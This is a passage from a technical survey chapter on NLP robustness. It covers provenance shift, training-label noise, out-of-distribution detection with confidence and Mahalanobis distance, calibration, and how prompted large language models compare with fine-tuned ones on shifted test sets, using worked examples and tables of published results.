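In practice, misleading patterns often arise when a developer pools data from several places. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, describe a system that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites. One site deliberately collected notes from patients likely to have such mentions, so mentions are common in that site's training data. Notes from a site often have recognisable features, such as an abbreviation only its staff use, and the model can learn to treat that site's features as evidence of substance abuse. If the site later sends all its notes, the model will overestimate how many contain a mention. Tan and colleagues call this provenance shift, a change in the link between a document's source and its label.

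In provenance shift, the sources are the same in training and in use, so no new kind of text needs to appear. This makes it the text equivalent of the indoor cats and outdoor dogs example, and by the rule of thumb, pretraining should not repair it.

Tan and colleagues simulated the problem in three collections: notes that may mention drug abuse, hospital records with patient deaths as the label, and hate speech from two datasets. They sampled the training data so that about 20% of the texts from one source and 80% from the other had the positive label, then reversed the shares in the shifted test set. Each source and each label still made up half of the data. The measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's accuracy on the combination of source and label where it does worst.

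| Training method | Drug abuse | Patient deaths | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Repeating examples from small groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Discarding examples from large groups | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 |

Under ordinary training, the worst-group score on the hospital records was below 0.50, the score expected from guessing between two labels. Choosing a better point to stop training did not help, because the shifted score never approached the in-distribution score. Across five training runs, the in-distribution score did not predict the shifted score. The strength of the reversal predicted it much better, with an R² between 0.86 and 0.97.

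Discarding data works because it removes the misleading pattern. In the website example, the layout agrees with the label in 16 of the 20 reviews of each class. If we keep the 4 reviews in which it disagrees and only 4 of the 16 in which it agrees, with the word still right in 3 of those 4, the layout no longer predicts the label. Its best weight falls from 1.39 to 0, and the weight on the word stays at 1.10. This discards 24 of the 40 reviews. Tan and colleagues tested 15 more elaborate methods, and none had a higher average than the two simple ones. The developer needs to know the source of each training text and to have some examples of every combination of source and label. If the misleading feature has hundreds of values, many of them rare, balancing them leaves very little data.

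Tan and colleagues compared training methods, not pretrained and from-scratch models, so their results don't show how much pretraining helps. Luu and colleagues' study of political tweets provides more relevant evidence. The balance between the parties reversed, and newer labels helped far more than extra pretraining on newer tweets. The topics of the tweets also changed, so this isn't a pure case of a changed relation between text and label, but it suggests that unlabelled text is a poor remedy for such a change.

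### Wrong labels in the training data

Mislabelled training examples cause a different kind of failure. The label-flipping experiment by Mishra and colleagues, described earlier, measures how well models tolerate these errors, not how well they handle a shifted test set.

Random errors also differ from a misleading pattern. Suppose that a review with certain words is truly positive with probability *p*, and that someone flips each training label with probability 0.3. The share of positive labels that the model sees for such reviews is

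$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

This is above one half exactly when *p* is. The flips weaken the evidence but never reverse it, so a model that learns only general patterns should lose little. A model loses more if it memorises individual training examples, including the wrong ones.

With 30% of labels flipped, the pretrained models lost more points than the word2vec LSTM. Whether the large transformers still finish ahead depends on which of the paper's two appendix tables we read. The first lists each model's maximum validation accuracy, and the second lists the models by family.

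| Model | No flipped labels | 30% flipped, first table | 30% flipped, second table |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa Large | 94.9 | 88.7 | 69.8 |
| BERT Large | 93.7 | 88.0 | 72.5 |
| BERT Base | 91.4 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| word2vec LSTM | 86.3 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 80.8 | 80.5 | 75.4 |

The two large transformers beat the LSTM by more than 5 points in the first table but trail it by more than 10 in the second. Mishra and colleagues do not explain the difference. Taking the maximum may have selected a favourable run or point in training, which would inflate the scores of models whose accuracy fluctuates.

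Their main summary compares families of models by taking the best model in each family at each noise level from the second table. The transformers' score of 94.3% without flips comes from RoBERTa and their 80.4% with flips from BERT Base, so the apparent fall of 13.9 points compares two different models. In the second table, RoBERTa fell by 24.5 points and BERT Base by 11.0. The summary also puts the LSTM ahead of every transformer at 30% noise, which contradicts the paper's claim that transformers are more accurate at every noise level.

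BERT Base ends up below the word2vec LSTM in both tables, but neither the tables nor the measure that Mishra and colleagues propose can show whether large pretrained models tolerate wrong labels better than from-scratch ones. The measure divides the change in the share of flipped labels by the change in accuracy, so a model scores well if its accuracy changes little, however accurate it is. The average of word2vec vectors gets the best score, although it was the least accurate model on clean labels.

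The gap between training and validation accuracy shows which models memorised the flipped labels. A model with 88.7% validation accuracy that memorised none of them should match about 65% of the training labels, 23 points lower. On IMDb, RoBERTa's training accuracy was 22.8 points below its validation accuracy, about as expected. The GloVe ConvNet's was 22.6 points above, so it had memorised many wrong labels. On SST-2, RoBERTa's two accuracies were about equal, which could mean that it memorised some errors or that training failed. Some runs do seem to have failed, since RoBERTa scored 50.9%, no better than guessing, with 70% of labels flipped.

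The evidence is more favourable for image models. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) reports that pretraining can make models more robust to corrupted labels and that longer training hurts, whereas longer training helped on HANS. A rare but correct counterexample and a wrong label both contradict the main pattern, and a model that trains for long enough will probably learn both. A developer who suspects label errors therefore has a reason to stop early, while one who suspects a shortcut has a reason to continue, and the standard test may not show which problem the data have.

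## Recognising text unlike the training data

Most of the tests so far assume that unfamiliar text has a correct label, but some text has none. A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews can answer only "positive" or "negative", so it will give one of those labels to a post about motorcycle parts. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, mention a flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers. In such cases the program should pass the text to a person instead of guessing. To do that, it needs out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, a way to recognise text unlike its training data.

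A detector gives each text an anomaly score and flags the texts that score above a threshold. The simplest score uses only the classifier's own output. A classifier's last layer produces a number *z* for each label, and the softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If a classifier's logits for two labels are 2 and 0, softmax converts them to probabilities of 88% and 12%. Logits of 0.2 and 0 give 55% and 45%. The largest probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is the classifier's confidence, and the anomaly score is its negative. With two labels, confidence can't fall below 50%.

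This method assumes that a classifier is less confident about text it cannot sensibly label. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because it only rewards high probabilities for the correct labels of the training texts.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a sentiment classifier reads ten ordinary reviews and twenty unfamiliar texts, with these invented results.

| Confidence | Ordinary reviews | Unfamiliar texts |
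|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0 | 1 |
| 97% | 5 | 0 |
| 92% | 2 | 0 |
| 88% | 0 | 5 |
| 80% | 2 | 0 |
| 70% | 0 | 6 |
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 55% | 0 | 8 |

FAR95 is the share of ordinary texts that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, so lower is better. Here that means catching 19 of the 20 unfamiliar texts, so the detector has to flag everything with a confidence of 88% or less. That includes three of the ten reviews, so FAR95 is 30%. A detector with random scores flags the same share of both groups at any threshold, so its FAR95 is 95%.

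AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The 20 unfamiliar texts and ten reviews form 200 pairs. The eight texts at 55% confidence are below all ten reviews, which gives 80 correctly ordered pairs. The six at 70% give 54, the five at 88% give 35, and the one at 99% gives none. AUROC is therefore 169/200, or 84.5%, compared with 50% for chance.

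A single text can affect the two measures very differently. If one of the five texts at 88% had a confidence of 99% instead, AUROC would fall only to 81%, but FAR95 would rise from 30% to 100%, because the threshold needed to catch 19 texts would rise to 99% and flag every review. FAR95 depends almost entirely on the few unfamiliar texts that the classifier is most confident about.

Some papers reverse the measure and report the share of unfamiliar texts accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the ordinary ones. This is a miss rate, though it is often called FAR95 or FPR95. In the table above, accepting at least 95% of the ten reviews means accepting all ten. The threshold then also accepts 12 of the 20 unfamiliar texts, a miss rate of 60%. The same scores therefore give 30% or 60% depending on the direction of the measure, while AUROC is the same either way.

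### The 2020 experiment

Hendrycks and colleagues applied the confidence method to the models from their study of generalisation. They trained each one on SST-2, the critics' sentences, and compared its confidence on SST-2 test sentences with its confidence on text from five collections that none of the models had trained on. These were 20 Newsgroups (online posts on subjects such as computer hardware and space), Multi30K (image captions), WMT16 (English sentences from a translation dataset), and two inference sets, RTE and SNLI, with each premise and hypothesis joined into one text.

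| Model | Mean FAR95 | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words | 88.4 | 54.2 |
| word2vec LSTM | 92.2 | 49.3 |
| GloVe LSTM | 85.4 | 60.4 |
| GloVe ConvNet | 63.1 | 72.5 |
| DistilBERT | 42.5 | 83.1 |
| BERT Base | 33.0 | 88.1 |
| BERT Large | 30.5 | 88.4 |
| RoBERTa | 43.0 | 88.7 |

The word2vec LSTM does about as well as chance on both measures, and every pretrained model beats every from-scratch one. But catching 95% of the unfamiliar texts with BERT Base would also mean flagging a third of ordinary reviews. Hendrycks and colleagues describe detection with pretrained transformers as far from perfect.

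Accuracy does not fully explain the ranking. On SST-2, the word2vec LSTM is more accurate than the GloVe ConvNet (87.5% versus 84.8%), but its FAR95 is 29 points worse. Higher accuracy does not reliably improve detection in image recognition either, so the researchers did not expect the transformers to do so well.

The averages hide large differences between the five collections. The table gives FAR95 first and AUROC second.

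| Unfamiliar text | Bag-of-words | word2vec LSTM | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 100 / 17 | 94 / 44 | 35 / 83 | 22 / 90 |
| Multi30K | 61 / 77 | 92 / 55 | 22 / 93 | 61 / 89 |
| RTE | 100 / 63 | 93 / 36 | 32 / 89 | 36 / 90 |
| SNLI | 81 / 56 | 92 / 53 | 28 / 92 | 29 / 92 |
| WMT16 | 100 / 58 | 90 / 58 | 48 / 85 | 65 / 83 |

### Why a word-counter is so sure about newsgroup posts

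An AUROC of 17 is much worse than chance. If we draw one newsgroup post and one film review at random, the bag-of-words model is more confident about the post 83% of the time.

Text length is one likely reason. A model that adds up a weight for each word gets a larger total, positive or negative, from a longer text. Suppose the weights average zero with a standard deviation of 0.3 and behave as if independent. The total for *n* words then has a standard deviation of 0.3√*n*. This is 1.3 for a 19-word sentence, and a total of that size gives a confidence of 79%. For a 300-word post it is 5.2, which gives 99.5%. The model can therefore be nearly certain about the long post because of words unrelated to sentiment. The same model reaches an AUROC of 77 on image captions, which are short.

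But length can't be the whole explanation, because the model that averages word2vec vectors divides by the number of words and still scores only 19 on newsgroup posts. A more general problem is that this kind of classifier's confidence depends on how far a text is from the boundary it learned between positive and negative reviews, not on how close the text is to the training texts. Posts about modems may all be far from that boundary, on the same side.

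### Why RoBERTa has a worse FAR95 than BERT

RoBERTa generalised best in the same study, yet its mean FAR95 is 10 points worse than BERT Base's. Hendrycks and colleagues give no reason. The gap comes from Multi30K and WMT16. On the other three collections, RoBERTa does better, with an average FAR95 of 29.0 against BERT Base's 31.7.

RoBERTa's AUROC on the captions is 89, 4 points below BERT Base's, but its FAR95 is 39 points higher. As in the invented example, RoBERTa probably orders most captions and reviews correctly but gives extremely high confidence to slightly more than 5% of the captions, which pushes the threshold into the range where most reviews lie.

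RoBERTa may be confident because it generalises well. A model with a good grasp of sentiment could easily classify a caption about children laughing on a beach as positive, even though it is not a review. If so, the same ability that helps RoBERTa with viewers' reviews makes it worse at recognising text unlike its training data. This explanation is a guess, and the figures seem to come from a single training run, which makes a measure as sensitive as FAR95 less reliable.

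### Measuring distance instead of confidence

The confidence method ignores most of what the encoder computes. Before the output layer, an encoder represents each text as a list of several hundred numbers. A detector can compare this list with the lists for the training texts and flag the text if its list is far from all of them.

Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, tested this on requests to dialogue systems. They first fine-tuned the encoder to recognise the known intents, such as asking about the weather. They then calculated the average representation μ of each intent and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the training representations vary in each direction around their averages. The anomaly score of a text with representation *h* is its squared Mahalanobis distance from the nearest average:

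$$d(h) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix Σ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training texts vary little. Suppose a representation has only two numbers, with a variance of 4 in the first and 0.25 in the second. A text 2 units from the average along the first direction has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1, while a text 2 units away along the second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16. Ordinary Euclidean distance is the same for both texts, and it did far worse in the tests.

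The researchers used three datasets. CLINC150 has 150 intents plus requests that fit none of them, and ROSTD adds vague or emotional remarks to a set of 12 intents. SNIPS has seven intents, and the researchers removed some from training to serve as the unfamiliar ones. The table gives AUROC and then FAR95 in the same direction as in 2020, averaged over ten runs.

| Model and score | CLINC150 | ROSTD | SNIPS |
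|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-words, confidence | 91.5 / 31.7 | 94.2 / 30.5 | 92.4 / 30.7 |
| LSTM, confidence | 90.9 / 31.2 | 73.7 / 63.0 | 81.7 / 49.9 |
| ConvNet, confidence | 94.1 / 26.4 | 95.2 / 22.2 | 93.7 / 24.4 |
| ConvNet, distance | 95.2 / 16.4 | 98.1 / 7.6 | 87.1 / 49.3 |
| RoBERTa, confidence | 97.1 / 11.6 | 99.3 / 2.2 | 95.3 / 25.5 |
| RoBERTa, distance | 98.4 / 6.8 | 99.8 / 0.5 | 97.6 / 12.3 |

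RoBERTa with the distance score is best everywhere. It cuts false alarms by about half or more compared with RoBERTa's own confidence.

The bag-of-words model, which was barely better than chance in 2020, has an AUROC above 91 on all three collections. All the texts are short requests, so length no longer inflates its confidence, and with 150 labels it may spread its probability over many of them when a request is unfamiliar. The claim that from-scratch models cannot detect unfamiliar text therefore depends heavily on the 2020 set-up, which had two labels and unfamiliar texts from entirely different tasks.

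On SNIPS, the gap between pretrained and from-scratch models almost disappears when both use confidence to detect unfamiliar text. The ConvNet's FAR95 is 24.4 and RoBERTa's is 25.5. RoBERTa's result has a standard deviation of 22 points because it depends on which intents the researchers remove. Detection is much harder if two similar intents are on opposite sides of the split.

Podolskiy and colleagues looked at the representations to see why distance works so well with RoBERTa. After fine-tuning on CLINC150, the average representations of the 150 intents were nearly at right angles to one another, with a mean cosine similarity of 0 compared with 0.35 for the ConvNet. Requests clustered tightly around these averages, so the training data used only about 150 directions, far fewer than the representation has. Unfamiliar requests deviated in the remaining directions, where even a small deviation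 produces a large distance. Neither the ConvNet's representations nor RoBERTa's before fine-tuning had this structure.

Most of the remaining errors involve text related in meaning to the training data. For example, CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted a request to read one. Compressing the model did little harm to detection with the distance score but harmed detection with the confidence score, which fits the 2020 result that DistilBERT detects unfamiliar text less well than BERT Base.

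### Fine-tuning that leaves room between the labels

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, changed the fine-tuning itself. Their idea is that if texts with the same label form a tight cluster and the clusters lie far apart, unfamiliar text is more likely to land in the empty space between them. They added a second term to the usual training loss, with two parts:

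$$L_{\text{pos}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \lVert h_i - h_p \rVert^2$$

$$L_{\text{neg}} = \sum_i \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{n \in N(i)} \max\left(0,\; \xi - \lVert h_i - h_n \rVert^2\right)$$

*P*(*i*) contains the other texts in the training batch with the same label as text *i*, and *N*(*i*) contains those with a different label. The positive part penalises any distance between texts with the same label. The negative part penalises pairs with different labels whose squared distance is less than a margin ξ, which is the largest squared distance between two texts of the same label in the batch. If ξ is 4, a pair with different labels at a squared distance of 1 adds 3 to the penalty, and a pair at 5 adds nothing. Training uses texts with other labels in place of unfamiliar text.

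RoBERTa Large was fine-tuned on SST-2, IMDb, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10 (questions sorted by the kind of answer they need) in turn, and tested on text from other tasks. The table gives AUROC and then the miss rate, averaged over five runs.

| Training and score | Trained on SST-2 | Average of four training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, confidence | 88.9 / 61.3 | 94.1 / 35.0 |
| Ordinary, distance | 96.9 / 18.3 | 98.5 / 7.3 |
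| Contrastive, confidence | 89.7 / 49.2 | 93.0 / 33.7 |
| Contrastive, distance | 99.9 / 0.6 | 99.5 / 1.7 |

Most of the improvement comes from replacing confidence with distance, which alone reduces the average miss rate from 35.0% to 7.3%. Adding contrastive training reduces it to 1.7%, but contrastive training barely helps if the detector still uses confidence. It has almost no effect on accuracy, which was 96.3% on SST-2 compared with 96.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

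These results also help to explain RoBERTa's poor FAR95 in 2020. With SST-2 as the training set, the distance score reduces RoBERTa's miss rate from 57.3% to 5.5% on Multi30K and from 69.4% to 17.2% on WMT16, the two collections on which it had trailed BERT. When both models use the distance score, the average miss rate is 7.3% for RoBERTa Large and 13.3% for BERT Large. RoBERTa's representations therefore separate captions from reviews, but the output layer loses this information when it reduces them to two probabilities.

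The test sets are easy, though, because the unfamiliar text comes from a different task. In a harder test, Zhou and colleagues removed one label from the training data and used its texts as the unfamiliar ones. With contrastive training and distance, AUROC was 76.6 on TREC-10 and 78.5 on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 73.7 and 76.4 for ordinary confidence. The miss rate was 72.7% on 20 Newsgroups and 61.3% on TREC-10, where confidence did better at 56.5%.

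### An encoder without fine-tuning

If distance is what matters, a detector may not need a fine-tuned encoder. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) used pretrained RoBERTa Base without fine-tuning, calculated the averages and covariance of its embeddings of the task's training texts, and applied the same Mahalanobis distance. The table compares its miss rate with that of a normally fine-tuned copy.

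| Ordinary text, then unfamiliar text | Fine-tuned | Not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, then SST-2 | 8.7 | 0.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups, then RTE | 28.5 | 0.0 |
| 20 Newsgroups, then IMDb | 20.6 | 1.2 |
| IMDb, then SST-2 | 61.8 | 0.4 |
| News articles, then news articles in other categories | 46.7 | 93.9 |

The encoder without fine-tuning is almost perfect in the first four rows. In the last row, the other news categories, its AUROC is 55.0, about as good as guessing, and fine-tuning raises it to 87.7. A score that uses the distance to nearby training texts instead of label averages does better on those categories, with an AUROC of 81.6 before fine-tuning and 92.5 after.

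This happens because pretraining places each collection of texts in its own cluster, regardless of the task's labels, and fine-tuning then splits that cluster into one for each label. An unfamiliar text often falls between the new clusters. When unfamiliar articles come from the same news site as the training articles, they all share one cluster until fine-tuning separates the categories. One pass of fine-tuning increased the measured separation between known and unknown categories from 0.1 to about 12 degrees.

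Contrastive fine-tuning also looked weaker in this comparison. With RoBERTa Base trained on 20 Newsgroups, its miss rate on RTE was 31.2%, no better than ordinary fine-tuning. It did much better on SST-2, with a miss rate of 1.5%. Zhou and colleagues had reported 11.1% on RTE with the larger RoBERTa.

The encoder can't do the classification without fine-tuning because it hasn't learned the labels. Training only a new output layer is a poor compromise. On 20 Newsgroups, it reached 61% accuracy after 100 passes through the data, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues suggest stopping fine-tuning early. On RTE, the AUROC of one of their fine-tuned models fell from 95.5 after one pass to 91.9 after ten. A developer could also keep two copies, one untouched for detection and one fine-tuned for classification, if running both is practical.

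The near-perfect scores warrant some caution because text datasets often differ in obvious ways. Arora and colleagues trained a simple word-count classifier on examples from both datasets in each of twelve sentiment and inference pairs, and it told them apart with an AUROC of at least 96.7 on every pair. A real detector's task is harder because it has no examples of the unfamiliar text, but the datasets are still very different.

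### A change of background or a change of meaning

The opposite results for other collections and for other news categories fit Arora and colleagues' distinction between two kinds of unfamiliar text. In a background shift, the features that change are unrelated to the label. For example, film and book reviews use much the same words of praise, but film reviews contain "movie" where book reviews contain "book". In a semantic shift, the features that determine the label are the ones that change, usually because the text belongs to a class absent from training.

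A short derivation shows why confidence is a poor detector of background shift. Split a text *x* into semantic features *s* and background features *b*, and assume that the two are independent and that the background does not depend on the label *y*. Then

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(x \mid y)\,p(y) = p(b)\,p(s \mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(s \mid y)\,p(y)$$

The term *p*(*b*) is the same for every label, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. An ideal classifier's confidence would therefore be the same whether the background was familiar or not. This argument assumes exact independence, which real text doesn't have, so a real classifier's confidence changes slightly with the background.

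The alternative is to estimate how probable the text itself is. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the training texts without their labels and flagged texts to which it gave a low average probability per token. This density score responds to both background and meaning. The table combines AUROC scores from their study and from the study by Uppaal and colleagues.

| Detector | IMDb, then SST-2 | News, then other news categories |
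|---|---|---|
| Confidence of fine-tuned RoBERTa | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Text probability under GPT-2 | 96.9 | 60.2 |
| Distance, fine-tuned RoBERTa | 89.3 | 87.7 |
| Distance, RoBERTa without fine-tuning | 99.6 | 55.0 |

The two teams divided the news categories differently, so the rows of the last column are only roughly comparable across teams, but the pattern is clear. Text probability and distance without fine-tuning, which use no knowledge of the task, are excellent at detecting a change of background but poor at detecting a change of meaning. The two fine-tuned detectors perform more evenly across both kinds of change. Fine-tuning apparently makes a detector less sensitive to the background and more sensitive to the labels.

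Both of Arora and colleagues' methods did badly on some artificial challenge sets. The GPT-2 detector had an AUROC of 4.5 on MNLI-style inference pairs that test antonyms, because these pairs repeat most of their words and language models give high probability to repetitive text. It reached 98.3 on HANS, an inference set built from templates that look nothing like MNLI. Confidence had an AUROC of 55.0 on HANS, since a classifier that relies on word overlap remains just as confident there.

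### Should a detector flag text that the classifier handles well?

A high detection score on a background shift isn't always desirable. In tests by Arora and colleagues, RoBERTa fine-tuned on SST-2 had an accuracy of 93.8% on SST-2 and 94.4% on Yelp reviews. The classifier's confidence detected the shift to Yelp with an AUROC of 57.5, close to chance, while the GPT-2 detector reached 98.7. A company that used the GPT-2 detector to decide which reviews to send to human readers would send nearly all its Yelp reviews, although the classifier would have labelled 94% of them correctly.

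Confidence is a poor detector of new text here partly because the classifier is usually right about that text and so ought to be confident. When the researchers trained on RTE and tested on SNLI, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.0% and the AUROC of confidence fell to 45.1, slightly worse than chance. When they trained on SNLI and tested on MNLI, accuracy fell by 12.2 points and the AUROC was 75.6.

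Researchers disagree about what counts as unfamiliar. Zhou and colleagues do not count SST-2 as unfamiliar to a classifier trained on IMDb, or the reverse, because the two datasets have the same two labels and a classifier can reasonably accept either. Uppaal and colleagues do, so a detector scores well in their test by rejecting critics' sentences that a classifier trained on IMDb would mostly get right. They describe this as the more conservative choice, better suited to medicine or finance, where a wrong answer is worse than an unnecessary referral. It is probably the wrong choice for a review classifier.

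The answer also affects how we judge pretraining. The 2020 collections contain no film reviews, so a low AUROC on them is a failure. On text from the same task, a low AUROC may only mean that the model generalises.

### Confidence that matches accuracy

Calibration avoids the need to decide which texts are unfamiliar. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Desai and Durrett argue that detecting unfamiliar text assumes a sharp boundary between domains, while calibration also covers cases where one kind of text changes gradually into another. They were among the first to study the calibration of large pretrained models, and they tested it on both familiar and shifted text.

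The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts *N* predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and gets 75 right, and another 100 at 60% confidence and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and 0, so the calibration error, which is their average, is 7.5 points.

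A shift breaks calibration if accuracy falls and confidence doesn't fall with it. Desai and Durrett found that accuracy dropped from SNLI to MNLI by 27.4 points for ESIM and 12.4 for RoBERTa. If both models were perfectly calibrated on SNLI and kept the same average confidence on MNLI, they would be overconfident by those amounts. A smaller drop in accuracy therefore helps calibration under shift, whether or not the model's confidence responds to the new text. Arora and colleagues reviewed studies of calibration and concluded that pretrained transformers are better calibrated than earlier models but still leave room for improvement.

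Temperature scaling, a common repair, divides all the *z* values by a constant τ before the softmax. With values of 2 and 0, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 88% to 73% without changing the predicted label. For a classifier with two labels, this can improve calibration but not detection. Confidence then depends only on the difference between the two values, so dividing by τ keeps the texts in the same order of confidence. AUROC and FAR95 depend only on that order, so they do not change. With more than two labels, the order can change.

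Another fix is to train a second, simpler model to predict whether the classifier's answer is right. *CATfOOD* (2023) notes that small language models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated, and describes a calibrator of this kind, a random forest trained on 500 examples with known answers. It uses the classifier's confidence and other features of the text, and its output replaces that confidence. If the examples come from the old source, the calibrator may be unreliable on the new one.

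### Larger and newer models

The detection experiments above used encoders and language models with at most about 355 million parameters, published between 2018 and 2019. Some current language models are thousands of times larger, and these results don't show how well the probabilities or representations of current models separate familiar from unfamiliar text. Within the older range, larger size helped somewhat. Podolskiy and colleagues found that larger models detected better, clearly on CLINC150 and slightly on ROSTD. Arora and colleagues found that a larger RoBERTa closed much of the gap to GPT-2 when the background changed from IMDb to Yelp, but did no better on new news categories.

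A larger pretraining collection also makes "unfamiliar" text harder to define, because a model pretrained on most of the public web has probably seen newsgroup posts, captions and film reviews. Uppaal and colleagues define familiar text by the task's own training set, not by the pretraining data, and this definition works for any later model.

In 2026, fine-tuned classifiers were still overconfident on unfamiliar text, and some detectors of AI-written text labelled human writing as machine-made with near certainty. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* reduced this error by adapting the detector with a few labelled examples from the new kind of writing, which lowered the predicted probability of AI authorship for many of the human-written texts. A weighted combination of the adapted and original detectors also helped, but both methods recovered only part of the lost performance and need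 labelled text from the new source.

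## Whether prompting keeps what fine-tuning loses

A developer can use a pretrained language model without fine-tuning it by writing a prompt that describes the task and contains the text to label. This is called zero-shot use if the prompt has no solved examples, and in-context learning if it has a few. Neither method changes the model's weights.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, and some researchers think this makes the model less robust. In their view, pretraining on text from many sources gives a model broad competence, and fine-tuning on one source replaces part of it with behavior that suits that source. For example, a model fine-tuned on questions about Wikipedia might learn to look for names and dates, which would work poorly on product reviews. A prompted model has not been fine-tuned, so it should lose less when the source changes.

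### Prompted models and the trend line

Awadalla and colleagues' study of question answering included models prompted with no examples and models prompted with one or four random examples from SQuAD. Both groups scored much higher on average on the other 15 datasets than the trend line for fine-tuned models predicts for models with the same SQuAD scores.

The smaller drop for prompted models doesn't mean that they answered more of the unfamiliar questions correctly. The best fine-tuned model scored over 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best prompted model, and the two did about equally well on the other datasets. Suppose a fine-tuned model scores 92 on SQuAD and 65 elsewhere, while a prompted one scores 80 and 65. The prompted model drops 15 points instead of 27, but only because it is worse at SQuAD. A developer with unfamiliar text would have no reason to prefer the prompted model on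 accuracy alone.

The set-up may have held the prompted models back, because the researchers cut each passage to 200 tokens and each example's passage to 100, which probably removed some answers. The advantage also varied by dataset. On SearchQA, which consists of quiz-show questions, only the large GPT-J and OPT 175B were more robust than the fine-tuned models when prompted.

Better evidence that fine-tuning narrows a model comes from giving the same model more training examples. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned two GPT models with more than a billion parameters each, GPT-2 XL and GPT-Neo, on between 16 and 1,024 SQuAD questions. As the number rose, SQuAD scores improved but effective robustness fell. If a model's SQuAD score rises from *x*₁ to *x*₂, its shifted score rises from *y*₁ to *y*₂, and β is the trend line, the change in effective robustness is

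$$(y_2 - y_1) - \bigl(\beta(x_2) - \beta(x_1)\bigr)$$

The extra examples helped less on other sources than the trend line predicts from the gain on SQuAD, but scores on those sources may still have risen.

### Language models on the harder tests

Prompting and fine-tuning can be compared on the five tasks in BOSS, the benchmark of deliberately hard shifts. Yuan and colleagues prompted three language models with solved examples from the source used to train the fine-tuned model. Each table cell gives the score on that source, followed by the average over the three shifted sets, calculated from the published scores. Scores are F1 in the last two rows and accuracy in the others.

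| Task | Fine-tuned model | LLaMA-7B | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 / 57.5 | 84.3 / 52.3 | 84.6 / 73.7 | 87.8 / 72.5 |
| Toxic comments | 88.6 / 59.6 | 89.7 / 47.8 | 78.2 / 68.3 | 60.2 / 70.4 |
| Inference | 89.4 / 45.5 | 39.8 / 30.3 | 71.2 / 53.2 | 68.1 / 49.5 |
| Names in text | 79.9 / 54.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 48.6 / 48.5 | 40.2 / 43.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 93.1 / 50.8 | 67.6 / 41.8 | 82.3 / 60.6 | 82.8 / 55.1 |

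The fine-tuned model beats both OpenAI models on every familiar source. On the shifted sets, both OpenAI models beat the fine-tuned model on every task except finding names. On that task, text-davinci-003's score barely drops, but it is nearly 6 points below the fine-tuned model's on the shifted sets. LLaMA-7B scores lower than the fine-tuned model on the shifted sets for all five tasks, so prompting this weaker model doesn't help.

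The comparison probably exaggerates the OpenAI models' advantage, because BOSS favours test sets on which a fine-tuned model did badly, and Yuan and colleagues chose its sentiment sets using the same fine-tuned scores that are compared here. On the sentiment sets that BOSS leaves out, other models have little room to beat the fine-tuned one.

The gap behind these averages also varies widely between shifted sets. Text-davinci-003 beat the fine-tuned model by 19 points on tweets and by 32 on SearchQA, but trailed it by 9 on questions about CNN articles and by 10 on WANLI, the inference set that GPT-3 generated. A model can answer quiz questions like SearchQA's from what it already knows, so that result may owe more to knowledge than to reading.

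A larger fine-tuned model closed part of the gap. After training on all of MNLI, T5-3B, with about 3 billion parameters, averaged 51.9% on the shifted inference sets, ahead of gpt-3.5-turbo and just behind text-davinci-003. It scored 90.6% on MNLI itself.

The source of the examples in the prompt mattered little. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the Amazon reviews in the prompt with labelled tweets, gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on tweets rose from 65.3% to 66.8%, but text-davinci-003's fell from 68.9% to 65.1%. Examples from the new source helped more in reading comprehension, where gpt-3.5-turbo gained 6 points on the CNN questions. Replacing old labelled tweets with recent ones made a far larger difference for fine-tuned models.

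All three language models date from 2022 and 2023 and are long superseded, so their scores say little about how current models perform.

### Newer models

Small fine-tuned classifiers still often beat prompted large models on text like their training data. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives F1 averaged over the labels. Prompted models have two scores, the first without examples in the prompt and the second with them.

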